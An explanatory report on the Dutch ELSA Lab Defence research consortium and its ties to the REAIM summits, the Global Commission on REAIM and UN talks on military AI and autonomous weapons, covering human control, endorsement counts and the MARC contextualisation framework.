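# The ELSA Lab Defence, the REAIM summits and Dutch diplomacy on military AI

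## What is the ELSA Lab Defence, and why does REAIM matter to it?

The ELSA Lab Defence is a Dutch research consortium that studies the ethical, legal and societal aspects of artificial intelligence in the armed forces. TNO, the Netherlands' organisation for applied research, leads the consortium, which is funded with public research money. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits where governments discuss how armed forces should use AI. The summits were held in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. In an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government credited the first summit with putting the subject on the international agenda.

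The ELSA Lab Defence is a research project with a grant and an end date, separate from the REAIM summits, which are a diplomatic process between states. The two share institutions, a government sponsor and some people. Jeroen van den Hoven and Roy Lindelauf, both members of the lab, also served on or advised the summits' expert commission. REAIM matters to the lab mainly because the summits deal with principles, such as human control over weapons, and the lab is trying to work out what such principles require of a particular robot or piece of software.

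### The basic concepts

ELSA stands for ethical, legal and societal aspects. Researchers study these while engineers design a technology and after people start using it. The term goes back to 1988 and to research on genomics and nanotechnology, according to *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI* (2023), a magazine from the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), a public-private partnership. Before writing specifications for a patrol robot with cameras, for example, an army would ask who may keep the footage and how residents will react.

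*Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) argues that people debating military AI often say "AI" when they mean one specific type of system, or use the word so loosely that nobody can tell what they mean. Two types come up constantly. A decision-support system analyses data and advises a commander but uses no force itself. It can still have deadly effects. As van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) point out in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead a human further down the chain to open fire. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. An example is an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat.

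International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its principle of distinction requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain, and precautions requires soldiers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Van Diggelen and three colleagues at TNO give an example from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the American soldiers below do not know whether families are inside. They can destroy the building, go in after the gunmen or withdraw. The researchers argue that the law's principles offer little guidance in a case like this, because the right choice depends on facts the soldiers lack.

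Human control requires people to understand and influence a system enough to answer for what it does. The TNO definition is stricter than most. It defines a "moral decision" as any decision that affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy or safety, and requires that humans be able to make all such decisions and that machines make none. A person who gets two seconds and no background information before approving a strike is not able to make that decision, so they are not in control and will merely take the blame for a badly designed system.

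Machines may, however, carry out a moral decision that people made earlier. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the ship its crew chose. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain acoustic signature is a less clear case, and an unmanned vessel that judges threats for itself is even less clear. The TNO researchers place all three on a spectrum and concede that only experts can judge where carrying out a decision ends and making one begins. They also distinguish prior control, exercised before the dilemma arises, from realtime control, exercised during it. Realtime control uses more current information than prior control but often leaves too little time to think, so a good design usually provides for both.

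One difficulty is that this definition also rules out any autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Read literally, that would exclude much decision support, since the label "hostile" influences what a commander does next.

### How the lab came about

In 2016 the association of Dutch universities started a Digital Society programme, which attracted many researchers but failed to secure lasting funding. From 2019 the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) developed the idea further as "ELSA Labs", where companies, government, researchers and citizens work together on one social problem. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) then ran a call for proposals on human-centred AI under the Dutch Research Agenda, a national programme for research on questions from society. Five ministries, including the Ministry of Defence, initiated the call, according to NL AIC's award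 announcement. Security Delta's *Two ELSA Labs on 'Human-Centered AI for an Inclusive Society'* (2022) reports that this network of security organisations in The Hague helped match partners for two of the bids, with the city's support. Five projects, including the defence lab, won funding at the end of January 2022.

The €10.9 million often mentioned alongside the lab's name is the total for all five projects, as the NWO notice in CWI's *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs* (2022) shows. Leiden University (2022) put each project's grant at €2.1 million, which is credible because the University of Amsterdam's *AI, Media & Democracy Lab receives more than 2 million euros* (2022) reported the same amount for a sister lab. Five grants of €2.1 million add up to slightly less than the total, so the individual figures are probably rounded.

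Sources disagree about the lab's dates. Security Delta's *ELSA Lab Defence for Responsible AI Usage Officially Launched* reported an official start in September 2022. Leiden's award notice gave a period of five years beginning in 2022, while NL AIC and the Asser Institute (2022), a centre for international law in The Hague, gave five to six years for all the projects. Leiden University's later project page, *ELSA Lab Defence*, lists the lab as running from 2022 to 2027 but also describes it as a four-year project. The Asser Institute's *ELSA Lab Defence* page puts the start in June 2023, which may be when Asser's own share of the work began. September 2022 to 2027 fits most of these statements.

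### Who does what

Jurriaan van Diggelen of TNO leads the consortium, and TNO manages the project. NL AIC's *The Defence ELSA Lab* (2022) places the legal expertise at Leiden University and the Asser Institute, ethics at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), societal questions at The Hague University of Applied Sciences, and technology at TNO and the Netherlands Defence Academy, which educates Dutch military officers. The Hague University also runs a yearly public opinion survey. Asser took on refining the method and testing it on cases, through exercises, simulations and training for defence staff and policymakers. It also planned a platform where they could get advice on individual projects.

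Whether The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a think tank, belongs to the lab depends on which list one reads. The NL AIC page of March 2022 leaves it out, along with the Ministry of Defence and Security Delta. The award announcement and Asser's news item include all three, and so does the Dutch version of the lab's page at HCSS, which names Tim Sweijs for the think tank and three people for the ministry. The 2023 magazine clears up most of the confusion. There the ministry, HCSS and Security Delta form an advisory board, separate from the academic partners. (The same magazine has Tilburg University in one of its two partner lists and not in the other.)

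NATO's role is looser. Security Delta counted it among the parties involved and HCSS wrote of active cooperation, but NATO does not appear on the award lists, and the magazine mentions it only as a partner for exchanging good practice.

The ministry, by contrast, is involved at every stage. It helped initiate the call, joined the consortium, sits on the advisory board and is the customer for whatever the lab produces. According to the magazine, the lab will have succeeded if its solutions work and the advisory board accepts them into practice. The ministry's involvement gives the research a route into procurement, which many ethics projects lack, but it is also hard to reconcile with the lab's stated wish to be independent. None of the partner lists includes a peace or human-rights organisation, although the ELSA Lab model calls for the public as a full participant. The public takes part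 mostly through surveys, workshops and events.

### The question and the method

The lab's central question is how the Ministry of Defence can keep up with its rivals and stay in front in military technology without giving up ethical, legal and social values. The concern is that, as long as nobody knows which systems are acceptable and under what conditions, the forces may either use AI in too many situations without thinking through the consequences or avoid useful systems out of ignorance or fear.

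*ELSA-lab DEFENCE*, a page by Mondai, an AI centre on the TU Delft campus, has the clearest account of the work. The lab monitors technological, military and social developments around the world that could change attitudes to military AI. It studies how soldiers and the public see such systems, and how their views change over time and between situations. It is also developing a method for analysing, designing and evaluating military AI, using case studies to adapt existing approaches for use in defence. One of these is value-sensitive design, in which designers start from the values a product affects.

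Ivana Akrum, a TNO researcher and member of the lab, left the first national congress of ELSA Labs in December 2022 with the impression that nobody there knew what the method would look like. Akrum sketched a first draft in 4TU.Ethics' *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023). In this draft, researchers identify the values at stake through interviews, workshops, observation and existing frameworks. Designers turn each value into a norm and each norm into a technical requirement, and record their reasons, since there is no single correct translation. For a robot, safety might become the norm "keep away from bystanders" and then a minimum distance in metres. The team then assesses the design's effects, both measurable ones and vaguer social ones, redesigns where needed, and repeats the process after deployment because values change. Akrum's use cases were early warning against cognitive warfare,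 non-lethal autonomous robots and decision-support systems.

A draft like this lets an outsider trace the choices that put a value into a machine. It cannot determine which value should take priority when two conflict. Its scale is also limited. NL AIC's *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI* (2024) reports that participants at a conference of the labs in Wageningen in June 2024 criticised their own tendency to look at single applications, such as transparency in one decision-support system, and to miss structural problems like the market power of big technology companies.

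By the end of the project, the lab wants to be an independent adviser on military systems that contain AI. It does not promise a general list of permitted and forbidden systems, arguing that what should be permitted depends on context and that the technology keeps changing. It would therefore have to tailor its advice to each case.

### A case: defending against cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare is NATO's term for operations that treat the human mind as the main battlefield, for instance by spreading false stories on social media. It is one of the lab's announced case studies, and van Diggelen, who leads the lab, has published a paper on it with three researchers from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The paper does not credit the lab or its funder, and its acknowledgements thank only the participants in a workshop series in Adelaide, so it is safer not to treat it as a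 product of the lab.

Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025) frame their design problem as a contest between two teams of humans and machines. The attackers run long manipulation campaigns, and the defenders try to keep online information reliable. AI gives both sides speed and an almost unlimited workforce. The researchers start from the April 2024 stabbings at Bondi Junction in Sydney. For about 14 hours, social media users blamed an uninvolved university student. Antisemitic and pro-Kremlin accounts pushed the false claim, and a mainstream broadcaster repeated it.

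In May 2024, ten experts in Adelaide broke each team's work down into functions and then discussed the risks. The values in conflict were freedom of speech, anonymity, privacy, safety and justice. An attacker's campaign does diffuse, hard-to-trace damage to trust in institutions or to relations between groups. The defender's measures immediately hurt identifiable people, who lose an account or see a post disappear. Objections to the defence are therefore much easier to state than objections to the attack, but the researchers warn against concluding that doing nothing is the ethical choice.

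They sorted the functions into three levels of risk, loosely modelled on the EU's AI Act. Psychological manipulation by the attacker is an extreme risk. Detecting hostile accounts, banning users and removing messages are high risks, because the software will make mistakes and may make them more often with minorities. Slowing the spread of a post, rewarding corrections and teaching users to spot manipulation are medium risks. They therefore propose using the medium-risk measures first, and banning users or removing messages only when absolutely necessary.

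One entry in the ranking is hard to defend. Deterrence, for the defender, may mean running cognitive attacks of its own, which raises the same problem with the principle of distinction as the enemy's attacks do, since both reach whole populations. The researchers rate it high and not extreme because it would serve to deter an aggressor, and they admit that this is controversial. (They also note that humanitarian law does not strictly cover cognitive warfare yet.)

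They reject full automation because a machine that silences a whistleblower leaves nobody to hold responsible, and because people may resent removal by an algorithm more than removal by a person. They also think a human signature at the end is not enough, since users accept a machine's advice too easily and the advice itself steers them, a problem the earlier TNO definition left open. They propose either software whose explanations prompt users to think critically about its advice, or a team in which people and machines shift tasks between them so that the people keep understanding the work.

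The researchers suggest giving such power over citizens' conversations to an agency of an elected government, the users themselves, leaders of online communities, or some mixture of these. They ask only that the people under this control accept those who exercise it. All of this rests on one scenario, a literature review and two workshops with ten experts, and there was no working system to test.

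## What have the REAIM summits and the UN talks agreed?

The three REAIM summits produced political documents that do not legally bind states. The documents set out how armed forces should test, supervise and take responsibility for AI, and each is more specific than the last. Fewer states endorsed the third document than the second, and the United States, China and Russia did not endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea also raised military AI at the UN General Assembly. The Netherlands chaired the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which ended in November 2026 without a clear decision to negotiate a treaty.

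### Why the Netherlands started

Before the first REAIM summit, states were already discussing autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group has met since 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. A single state can block its formal decisions. Its main result before REAIM was a set of 11 non-binding principles from 2019, according to *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, an analysis that the online law and security journal Just Security published a month after the first summit. The group did not cover software for logistics, intelligence or planning.

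In a December 2025 letter (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2025), the Dutch ministers of defence and foreign affairs trace REAIM to a request from parliament in its 2018–19 session. They say the government responded by starting an international dialogue on the opportunities and risks of military AI. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) instead traces REAIM to a 2021 motion that told the government to work on a treaty regulating autonomous weapons.

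Both requests may have played a part, but they were for different things. In its call for proposals for the first summit, *CFP REAIM 2023* (2022), the Government of the Netherlands left autonomous weapons to "the appropriate fora" and promised a next step on military AI more broadly. The summit therefore had a wider subject than the treaty on autonomous weapons that some in parliament may have wanted.

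### The Hague, 2023: the Call to Action

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries held the first summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Dutch government counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They could attend about 25 public panels. On the second day, representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met in private.

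The resulting Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points. Most of the first sixteen describe problems or concerns, and the last nine contain the call itself. The firmest promise is to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. Another point is the need for human oversight that takes account of people's limited time and capacities, as in the case of the officer with two seconds to approve a strike. The endorsers also accept that adopting AI too late may mean losing a military advantage and adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm.

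The call then invites states to write national strategies and share good practices, and research institutes to propose methods and practical solutions. The ELSA Lab Defence had just received its grant for this kind of work. The document refers to international law in general but doesn't contain the word "weapon" or the phrase "international humanitarian law".

RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, objected that inviting or welcoming states to act was too weak for so urgent a subject. It suggested that endorsers should have promised national plans, which the second summit could then have checked.

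The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the summit, with 12 guidelines. These included legal reviews and senior officials' oversight of high-consequence applications such as weapons. The guidelines were more demanding than the Call to Action, and neither text mentioned the other.

### Seoul, 2024: the Blueprint for Action

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands as co-host. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reported that government representatives from more than 90 states attended.

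The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), at 20 points, is shorter than the Call to Action but far more direct about war. It says that AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat, and AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations deserve particular attention. It names international humanitarian law. It also says that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that human involvement should include measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force".

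The Blueprint's most contentious sentence called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the demand beyond the launch order to the analysis behind it, so it could cover an early-warning system that uses AI to interpret radar data. RSIS (2025) ranked this among the Blueprint's three most important points, along with legal reviews and data governance.

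The endorsers also protected their own freedom to develop the technology. They stressed that work on responsible AI can proceed in parallel with research and innovation without hampering them, and they called for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" to governance. There was still little guidance on how a ministry or an army should carry any of this out. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* says the organisers of the next summit recognised this weakness.

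### The Global Commission's report

The Dutch government had already set up a body to fill that gap. It announced the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) in The Hague in 2023 and gave it two years to produce recommendations for states, armed forces and industry. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired 17 commissioners, and about 30 experts advised them. One commissioner, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had questioned at the first summit whether the "responsible AI" approach could prevent unethical uses.

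Prime Minister Dick Schoof presented GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025. Its main recommendation, responsibility by design, is that developers should build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage, and the organisations that use it should keep meeting them until they retire it. For instance, if a commander must be able to question a target recommendation, engineers have to design the interface to allow it, because training alone will not add that ability later.

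The commission organised three guiding principles, five core recommendations and guidance for each stage of a system's life around this idea. It wants informed human decisions and red lines on AI in nuclear decision-making. It proposes "layered" governance, which combines legal, ethical and operational limits with limits in space and time. Its matrix of military uses covers much more than autonomous weapons.

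The chair and commissioners take sole responsibility for the text, but the Dutch foreign ministry launched the commission, and ministries from the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Singapore commented during the drafting. HCSS ran the commission's secretariat. All six countries later endorsed the Pathways to Action. The report thanks no American, Chinese or Russian ministry for comments.

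### A Coruña, 2026: the Pathways to Action

Spain hosted the third summit on 4 and 5 February 2026, supported by the Netherlands and South Korea. The 28-point Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) declared that it was time to put the earlier principles into practice and took note of the commission's report.

The summit texts have become more demanding on legal reviews, in which lawyers check whether a weapon can be used lawfully. The Call to Action does not mention these reviews, the Blueprint encourages states to develop procedures for them, and the Pathways call for states to conduct them. The provisions on training have also become more demanding. Under the 2023 Call to Action, personnel "should sufficiently understand" AI systems, while under the 2026 Pathways they should go through a structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use.

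The Pathways also recommend that states link each system to the defined uses for which they have tested it, so that an army does not apply software validated for one task to another. States should keep audit trails, report incidents and build accountability into doctrine, rules of engagement (the orders on when and how a force may fight) and user interfaces. They might appoint a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". They could also share methods for legal reviews, hold joint exercises and consider lines of communication for a crisis.

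The Pathways build on the Blueprint and do not revoke it, but they no longer mention nuclear weapons or use the phrase "human control". Under the new text, decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the right degree of human involvement depends on the situation, the system and factors such as training and fatigue. This is more useful to a designer than the phrase "human control", but it also gives a government more room to decide that little involvement is enough.

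Zena Assaad's *Artificial Urgency*, published in Just Security in March 2026, praised the summit's outcome document as concrete and pragmatic but criticised much of the talk around it. Speakers kept mentioning "AI solutions" without saying what problem they solved, and the opening panel recommended shortening military procurement to keep up with the technology. Assaad responded that procurement is slow partly because it gives engineers time to verify that a system is safe and fit for service. The article also argued that AI has yet to deliver on its promises, which was hard to defend by late 2026. The point about procurement does not depend on that claim, because even a very capable targeting system needs testing.

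Assaad calls the Pathways "more prescriptive" than the Blueprint. That describes their content better than their force, since every recommendation is framed as an invitation to stakeholders "as applicable", and several are only to "consider" or "encourage" something. Assaad had also advised GC REAIM and reviewed its drafts, and so is not a complete outsider in approving a text that echoes the commission's report.

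### Who endorsed the documents

| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 on Spain's list | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Absent |

Sources differ most on how many states signed in The Hague. Just Security counted 57, DutchNews reported 60, and a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, gave more than 60. The two higher figures date from around the closing day, when Courthouse News wrote that twenty of the nations present had not signed. With 80 present, that also leaves about 60. The official list, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), includes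 territories as well as countries, which could account for a few extra names. The safest figure is 57, because Just Security published it a month later and counted only states. It is also consistent with the "over 50" that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, cited in 2026.

The South Korean ministry and the Dutch ministers' letter to the Tweede Kamer both report that 61 governments endorsed the Seoul summit's blueprint. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reported that some 30 other governments attended without endorsing the document.

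The counts of endorsers for A Coruña differ because states kept joining. Assaad's article gives 39, HCSS (2026) gives more than 40, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 "as of today". With 45 endorsers, support fell by about a quarter after Seoul, rather than by more than a third, as the figure of 39 would imply. The declaration also gained Austria, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons and did not endorse the Call to Action. The Spanish list does not include India, Brazil or South Africa, which attended the summit in The Hague but did not endorse the text there.

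According to Just Security, China objected in Seoul mainly to the sentence on nuclear weapons. That objection cannot fully explain its refusal in 2026, because the Pathways have no such sentence. China recommended working through the UN as early as 2023, so it may prefer that forum.

Assaad links the major powers' absence to the move to more detailed measures, but notes that none of them officially explained its decision. For the United States, the timing suggests a broader cause. In October 2025, before states had finalised the Pathways, the Trump administration voted against the Dutch–South Korean resolution at the UN, which the United States had supported a year earlier. It warned of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology and American forces. The American Political Declaration had already stalled after the change of administration. Just Security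 concluded that no major military power was now strongly engaged in REAIM, a serious loss because so much of the world's AI comes from American companies.

### The General Assembly and the Geneva exchanges

After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea submitted a resolution on military AI to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. It passed by a large majority and became resolution 79/239. The resolution affirms that international law, including humanitarian law and human rights, applies throughout the life of a military AI system, and asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others.

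In that report, published in June 2025, the Secretary-General recommended a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI. The two sponsors' second resolution, 80/58, arranged only three days of informal discussion in Geneva. The Assembly adopted it, again by a large majority. Such resolutions do not create binding rules either, but every UN member can vote on them, including the many that never endorsed a REAIM document.

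The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, with civil society present. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military* (2026) made recommendations on human rights, which the REAIM texts cover only briefly. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) described the UN discussions as a new forum for norms on military AI. Just Security had expected the discussions to prepare the way for an open-ended working group, a formal UN body open to all member states. The General Assembly would decide whether to create one.

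### The expert group on autonomous weapons

The Dutch government treats the talks on military AI and those on autonomous weapons as separate and complementary. It took the chair of the CCW expert group for 2024 to 2026, aiming for consensus on the elements of a possible instrument. Those elements included a definition of autonomous weapons, the role of human judgement and control, prohibitions, regulations and accountability.

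The group held the last session of this period from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Thibodeau (2026), in *Expert Backgrounder*, thought the session could prove pivotal. The group's final report contains what Willemsen (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, calls a foundational "set of elements" for developing and using such weapons. The report places few direct obligations on manufacturers. The HCSS analysis therefore recommends stronger technical standards and continuous legal reviews of modified systems, because a software update can change an approved weapon in ways that no lawyer has examined.

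The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, where, according to Travers's *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (2026), states were to discuss what could form the basis of a future instrument. States adopted a final declaration and approved estimated costs for 2027. But EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) reported that the mandate for further talks remained unresolved and that the conference's public report did not show whether binding negotiations would begin. The Dutch chairmanship thus ended with an agreed report, but it was uncertain whether it would be turned into law.

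This uncertainty also matters for REAIM. Just Security predicted in February that anything short of a full negotiating mandate would bring loud calls for a treaty through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The potential majority there is large, since 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, part of a separate series that Austria started in 2023 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). If states choose that route, they are unlikely to want a second formal process on military AI in general, and might merge the two subjects or let REAIM wait.

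### Are non-binding documents worth having?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, thinks REAIM's documents fall far short of what is needed. Before the A Coruña summit ended, Stop Killer Robots (2026) argued that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough, pointing to the use of military AI in Gaza and Ukraine. It wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others, and the same legal scrutiny for the wider range of systems that REAIM covers.

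Minister Brekelmans gave the Dutch answer in a speech in A Coruña, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans, 2026). Brekelmans described Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025, in which 117 drones trained with AI found and struck their targets. The minister called it unacceptable to entrust life-and-death decisions to machines without proper human agency and control, but said that "regulation must be practical" because AI has both civilian and military uses, governments see it differently and geopolitics matters.

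This is a good argument against expecting one treaty on all military AI. The same image-recognition software can sort holiday photographs or find tanks, and a ban on a general technique would be nearly impossible to verify. The argument is weaker against a treaty on autonomous weapons, for which the expert group under Dutch chairmanship had spent three years describing possible prohibitions and regulations. The Dutch government does not reject such rules, but it insists that the states which develop or use these weapons should be part of the talks, which gives those states considerable influence over the pace.

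Another difficulty with the practical approach is that the United States and China stayed out in 2026 even though the wording was still voluntary. States usually accept weak wording to keep powerful countries on board. The 45 endorsers can still use the agreement to align their testing, training and legal reviews, which could matter when they buy equipment or fight together, but it does not restrain the largest military powers.

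The Dutch international AI strategy of July 2026 fits this narrower ambition. It has three lines of action: targeted diplomacy, new partnerships with like-minded countries, and stronger European AI capacity and infrastructure. The government wants to reduce Europe's dependence on a few foreign providers. The announcement mentions defence innovation but neither REAIM nor autonomous weapons. In The Hague in 2023, the Netherlands brought the United States and China to endorse the same text. The new strategy relies mainly on countries that already agree with the Netherlands.

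## Which people, institutions and papers connect the lab to this diplomacy?

The strongest official link is a sentence in the December 2025 letter to parliament, where the ministers of defence and foreign affairs name the lab's research as part of the expertise the Netherlands uses for REAIM. Most other links are people and institutions that belong to the lab but acted under another name. The exception is a legal toolkit, which the Asser Institute credits to the lab itself.

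| Occasion | People involved | Acting for |
|---|---|---|
| Academic Forum, The Hague, 2023 | Jeroen van den Hoven, Filippo Santoni de Sio | TU Delft's Digital Ethics Centre |
| Session on algorithmic warfare, The Hague, 2023 | Tim Sweijs | HCSS and its partners |
| Session on explainability, Seoul, 2024 | Marta Bo, Taylor Woodcock | The Asser Institute's DILEMA project |
| GC REAIM, report of 2025 | Van den Hoven, Roy Lindelauf, Sweijs | The commission |
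| UN exchanges, Geneva, 2026 | Bo, Woodcock | The Asser Institute |
| Compliance Risk Framework and Toolkit, 2026 | Jonathan Kwik, Bo | The lab |

### What the ministers told parliament

In the letter, which the Tweede Kamer published, the ministers respond to a December 2024 motion for the government to keep a leading role in the international dialogue on military AI. They mention the lab in the passage on the A Coruña summit. The Netherlands had offered to help Spain by mobilising stakeholders, organising sessions and working towards a closing declaration with broad support. The ministers write that the country draws on the expertise it has built up in responsible military AI. Their examples are the Data Science Center of Excellence at the Netherlands Defence Academy, which the ministry is expanding; the academy's part in two international projects on how international law applies to AI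 in armed conflict; and the lab's research on human control and liability.

The ministers chose to name the lab, a research project, in a letter about foreign policy, in a paragraph that ends by linking the country's coordinating role to greater diplomatic and strategic influence. They do not write that the lab advised negotiators, drafted any text or ran a session. They also do not credit it with the blueprint for responsible AI policy in defence organisations that the Netherlands presented in March 2025 at a conference of RAISE, a UN research institute's platform for dialogue on military AI.

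*AI and defense: case studies from ELSA Lab Defense*, a 2025 publication by NL AIC, is cited for the lab's research. It is hard to trace, so it is difficult to check what the lab concluded about control or liability.

### Lab members at the summits

Van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio organised the academic part of the first summit with their colleague Stefan Buijsman, according to TU Delft's *Research for responsible AI in the military domain*. The lab's Dutch-language page at HCSS lists Van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio as participants. The list seems to date from the start of the project and does not show how much work each person did in the lab.

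The forum's organisers hoped to bring academic discussion closer to states' policy agendas and to find innovations that could help reconcile disagreements. According to TU Delft's *Digital Ethics Centre organises academic forum REAIM 2023* (2023), van den Hoven led a panel on "Design for Values", about turning values into design requirements for AI systems. Santoni de Sio led a panel on human control beyond lethal autonomous weapons. Both subjects are central to the lab's method. But the lab was only about five months old when the forum met, so the forum probably drew more on earlier work in Delft than on the lab's own work.

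At the same summit, HCSS hosted a session on where armed forces are testing and using autonomous weapons, how this harms civilians and how it could be controlled through politics and law. The co-hosts included Leiden University and a research centre of the Defence Academy. Three of the lab's partners therefore worked together on a REAIM session without using the lab's name.

The Seoul session was part of DILEMA, an Asser Institute project on keeping human agency over military AI. The session was about explainability, the ability to describe a system's internal workings in a way people can understand. The Asser Institute announced that the panel would discuss whether military AI needs to be explainable at all, and how to make explanations usable for soldiers during and after an operation. Besides the Asser researchers, the speakers were an engineer, a philosopher and an American military lawyer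 stationed in South Korea.

DILEMA and the lab are separate but closely connected projects. Berenice Boutin, who initially led Asser's contribution to the lab, said the new project would "build upon and complement" DILEMA in the Asser Institute's *Research funding for ELSA Lab Defence project on military artificial intelligence* (2022). Bo, who moderated the Seoul panel, later helped develop the lab's toolkit. Knowledge could easily pass between the projects, although the credit for the session belongs to DILEMA.

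None of the sessions that TU Delft, HCSS and the Asser Institute announced for The Hague and Seoul carried the lab's name. There is no sign of a lab session in A Coruña either, though a small one may have been missed.

### The overlap with the Global Commission

Van den Hoven had the most influential position of anyone from the lab, as a GC REAIM commissioner, a facilitator of one of its workstreams and a member of its five-person drafting committee. The commission credits the committee's members with a central role in shaping the report's structure and content.

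Van den Hoven may have brought ideas from his earlier work to the commission, whose report cites him in its footnotes. The discussion of human judgement and control cites a 2018 article on meaningful human control by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. The start of the recommendations cites two more of van den Hoven's publications, from 2015 and 2020, on designing for values and for human rights. All three are older than the lab. The lab and the commission therefore seem to have drawn on the same earlier research from Delft, which would explain why both want engineers to build values into a system from the beginning. This is an intellectual connection, but it does not show that the lab's own findings reached the commission.

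HCSS is the main institutional link. It sits on the lab's advisory board, and it became the commission's secretariat at the Dutch foreign ministry's request (HCSS, 2024). Sweijs, who represents HCSS on the lab's list of participants, was the commission's scientific adviser. In the days after the Seoul summit, the commission held a regional meeting and a symposium in Seoul with the Seoul International Law Academy, where commissioners and experts discussed the summit's results.

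Lindelauf belonged to the commission's expert advisory group. An expert's opinion is not automatically the commission's, and still less the lab's.

### The framework in Lindelauf's policy note

In May 2025, during a commission meeting in Abu Dhabi, GC REAIM released a policy note by Lindelauf and Herwin Meerveld, a lieutenant colonel in the Dutch air force. The note, *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025), sets out the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization (MARC) framework for working out what general principles require in a particular military operation.

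They start from NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, such as lawfulness, accountability, explainability and the mitigation of bias. Their first example is transparency. An underwater vehicle that looks for mines has to interpret noisy, uncertain signals and often react at once, so its operators need to see how confident the software is, and the vehicle needs a fail-safe. A satellite has a predictable orbit, and decisions about avoiding a collision usually take hours or days, so its operators can audit the software's reasoning before and after the manoeuvre.

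To apply the framework, planners first describe the mission along three dimensions:

- **Domain:** land, sea, air, space or cyberspace.
- **Type of operation:** offensive kinetic, offensive non-kinetic, defensive kinetic, defensive non-kinetic, or service and support. "Kinetic" means using physical force.
- **Phase of conflict:** peace, the grey zone between peace and open war, or high-intensity warfare.

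This gives 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 contexts. Planners can combine several when a mission crosses the boundaries between them, as hybrid warfare often does. They then discuss what each principle requires in that context, since the framework does not calculate an answer.

One worked case is a software agent that defends an electricity grid against hackers, a non-kinetic mission in the grey zone. Meerveld and Lindelauf expect full human control over weapons in high-intensity combat, but nobody can approve every action of this agent, because it has to respond to intrusions in real time. Accountability therefore shifts to the people who design and supervise it. They have to test it thoroughly and make its behaviour predictable, explainable and traceable. To act proportionately, the agent must stop an intruder without cutting off civilian services, violating another state's sovereignty or escalating the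 dispute. The armed forces would need to work openly with civilian agencies to keep the operation legitimate.

The other cases are deepfake detection and drone swarms that gather information in cities. A human supervising a swarm may have to follow many drones at once under great uncertainty, but removing that person raises legal problems and lets skills decay. Meerveld and Lindelauf want the degree of autonomy to adapt to the situation, but acknowledge that researchers have barely explored how to design this.

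They advise governments to keep a database of AI incidents, as aviation does with accidents and near misses. It would separate minor sensor errors from grave failures such as an autonomous weapon misfiring, and armed forces would use the records in simulations and training. They also advise governments to hold structured discussions for each context, using an existing method called guidance ethics. Soldiers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers analyse a case, identify the values at stake and agree on possible courses of action. They enter these in an online repository and revise them as they learn more.

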